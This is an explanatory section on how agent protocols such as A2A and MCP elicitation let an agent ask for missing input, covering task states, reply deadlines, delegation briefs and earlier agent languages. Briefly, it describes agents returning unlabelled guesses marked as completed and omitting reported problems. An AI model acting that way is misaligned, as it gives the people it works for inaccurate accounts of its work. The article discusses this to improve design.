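The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for agents that may come from different developers. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The agent or application that delegates work is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server. Neither needs access to the other's memory, tools or plans. A server that is missing part of its instructions therefore can't look it up in the client's context and has to ask the client.

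The protocol tracks each piece of work as a task with a state. "Submitted" and "working" are active states, and "completed", "failed", "canceled" and "rejected" are final. The work is interrupted in the "input-required" state, when the agent needs more information, and in the "auth-required" state, when it needs authorization. A ninth value, "unspecified", means the state is unknown.

With the planner as client and the researcher as server, the sales-figure request could go through these states:

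| State | What happens |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The planner asks for the annual sales figure, and the researcher's system creates a task with an ID |
| Working | The researcher opens the accounts and finds two years and two currencies |
| Input-required | The researcher asks, "Which year, and in which currency?" |
| Working | The planner replies "2025, euros" with the same task ID, and the researcher continues |
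| Completed | The researcher returns "60 million euros, 2025" |

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* has a similar example, in which a client asks an agent to book a flight and the agent asks where to fly from and to. An agent can also ask for clarification in an ordinary message before it creates a task.

Every message must have an ID, the sender's role and some content, which can be text, a file, a link or structured data. But Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's data fields, lists the message in a task's status as optional, so an agent could enter the input-required state without explaining what it needs. An agent entering the auth-required state, however, must attach an explanation unless the two sides have arranged another way to convey it.

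The reply comes from the client and has the role "user", even if the client is another agent. A planner can answer from its own brief or ask a person. If it is working on a task for a third agent, it can set that task to input-required and pass the question up. The developer decides which of these happens. In AG2, a framework for building agents, a remote agent's question triggers a function in the client's code. In the example in AG2's *Advanced*, a person types the reply.

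### When nobody replies

By default, a client that sends a message waits until the task ends or is interrupted, so it receives a question as soon as the agent pauses. A client that continues with other work instead has to check the task regularly, keep a connection open for updates or register an address for notifications. If the connection drops, the client may miss the status message that contains the question, so the specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. A client that reconnects should retrieve the task and read its current status.

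Neither the task nor its status has a field for a reply deadline. Unless a developer adds a time limit, a task can stay in input-required until the client cancels it. A developer who adds one must also decide what the agent should do when time runs out. The agent could mark the task as failed, or make a guess and clearly label it as one.

An unlabelled guess is hard to detect because the task's state is "completed" whether the researcher found the right figure or guessed. It is also awkward to correct because, according to A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a finished task cannot restart, so a planner that notices the wrong year has to open a new one. The same page advises agents to use the input-required state when they can't tell which earlier result a client wants them to change.

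### Elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to tools and data. The tools run on a server, which the application reaches through a client. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes how a server can ask the user for information while handling a request. If the company's accounts were available through an MCP tool, the server could send a form with two lists, one for the year and one for the currency.

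Forms can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and multiple-choice lists. Servers must not use them to request passwords or payment details, and must send the user to a web page for those instead. The client must show which server sent the request and let the user review the answers before sending them. The user can accept, decline or cancel, which includes closing the window without making a choice. Because the server can distinguish declining from canceling, it might offer an alternative if the user declines and ask again later if the user cancels.

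Clients that support default values should fill them in before the user responds. This saves effort, but a hurried user who sees "2024" already selected may approve the server's guess without checking it.

The July 2026 version of MCP changed how the protocol handles such questions. Previously, the original request stayed open while the user answered. In *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, the proposal for the change, Roth and McCaffrey (2026) point out that a large service runs on many machines, so the answer could reach a different machine from the one that asked. They also note that a user might take days or months to reply, or never reply.

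Now the server ends the original request with a result marked "input_required". The client collects the answer and sends the request again with the answer attached, along with a block of data in which the server may have saved its progress. Any of the service's machines can then finish the job, and none has to wait for the answer.

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* forbids servers to assume that the client will reply or try again. It also recommends that the saved data expire after a short time to prevent misuse, so a user who returns the next day may have to start over.

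MCP elicitation and A2A both use the phrase "input required", but they send the question to different places:

| | A2A | MCP elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The agent doing the work | The server that provides the tool |
| Who answers | The client, which may be another agent | The user, through the client |
| During the wait | The task stays open | The original request has ended |
| Ways to refuse | The client can refuse in a message or cancel the task | The user can decline or cancel |

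Asking the user is best when only the user knows the answer. In the sales-figure example, the planner already had the year and currency, so elicitation would interrupt the user unnecessarily. MCP also has a feature called sampling, which lets a server use the client's model (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). But in the official example, the model receives only a general question and a short system prompt, so it would not have the contents of the planner's brief unless someone included them.

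### KQML and FIPA ACL

Earlier agent languages had dedicated message types for questions. KQML (Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language), developed in the early 1990s, labelled each message with its purpose. An agent could send "ask-if" to find out whether a statement was true, and the other agent could reply with "tell", or with "sorry" if it had no answer.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents later standardized a similar language, FIPA ACL. An agent sends "query-if" to ask whether something is true, and "query-ref" to ask for the thing that fits a description. An agent that can't process a message replies "not-understood" and gives a reason. Messages can also have a "reply-by" time, which would help with the unanswered questions in A2A.

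LLM agents can ask questions in ordinary language, so they need such labels less. A label does let a program recognize a question and route it without interpreting the text. But "not-understood" would not have helped with the planner's request for "the annual sales figure", because the researcher first had to notice that the request, though easy to read, had several possible meanings.

### What a delegation brief should contain

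A good brief makes many questions unnecessary and tells the subagent when to ask the rest. Anthropic's account of its research system recommends that each brief include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on the task. AOrchestra's briefs add the criteria for success and relevant findings from earlier attempts, including what worked and what failed.

AOrchestra also tells subagents when to stop, based on how many steps they have left. On GAIA, a subagent must finish when five or fewer remain. The published prompts have no similar rule for when an input is missing.

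Like the blockers discussed earlier, such a rule should tell the subagent when to stop, what is missing, who can supply it and what to do in the meantime. The brief should also mark which details the orchestrator has assumed. A brief for the researcher might then look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Find the company's 2025 sales, as the starting point for a 2026 forecast |
| Output | One figure in euros, with the year and page number |
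| Sources and limits | Use the annual accounts and do not estimate |
| Stated by the user | 2025 and euros |
| Assumed by the planner | Sales exclude tax |
| When to stop | If two figures fit, or the page is hard to read, do not choose a figure |
| What to report | Send the planner both readings and the reason for the doubt |
| In the meantime | Look for the same figure elsewhere in the accounts |

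Ruan and colleagues tested the context part of the brief on 50 GAIA questions. They gave subagents the instruction alone, the instruction with the orchestrator's full context, or the instruction with a selection of relevant findings. The paper's results by difficulty level imply totals of 42, 42 and 46 correct answers respectively, or 84%, 84% and 92%. The paper gives the averages as 86%, 84% and 96%, which do not match those results. Selecting the context may well help, but a difference of four questions could be due to chance.

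Instructions to report problems have had mixed results. In one experiment, they reduced omissions in OpenAI's newest models. In another, instructions to report blocked web pages helped GPT-5 but not gpt-oss-120b. Neither experiment compared teams with and without an instruction to stop and ask for a missing input, so they don't show how much the last three rows of the example brief would help.

### What protocols permit and what agents do

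Even when a protocol gives systems a way to ask for information, few may use it. Roth and McCaffrey wrote in February 2026 that adoption of elicitation and similar features was very low or blocked for many remote MCP servers, because it was difficult to keep connections open and store the state of each request. The new design should make elicitation easier to adopt, but it doesn't make models better at noticing that information is missing.

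Developers also have to connect the model's question to the protocol. In AG2, the server's code has to call a particular function to put a task into the input-required state. If a model writes "Which year do you mean?" and the code treats all its text as a result, the task is marked completed and the analyst may receive the question instead of a sales figure.

The harness an agent runs in can greatly affect how often it asks questions. In AM-Bench, the same model asked far more often with one harness than with another. But the opportunity to ask is not enough, because agents in AM-Bench rarely asked about missing constraints.

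A2A's messages, statuses and results also have no standard confidence field, although developers can define one as an extension. An example extension in the specification attaches sources to a research summary, and another could attach a probability in the same way. The developers would have to agree on what the probability refers to. In the sales-figure example, it could be the chance that the researcher copied the figure correctly or the much lower chance that this was the figure the planner needed.

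The field might also be missing from some messages, because an agent that doesn't support the requested version of an optional extension should ignore the extension and continue. A missing number could harm a receiver that has learned to depend on it, as agents did in MASCAL's search tasks. If an untrained model fills in the field, the number will probably be too high.
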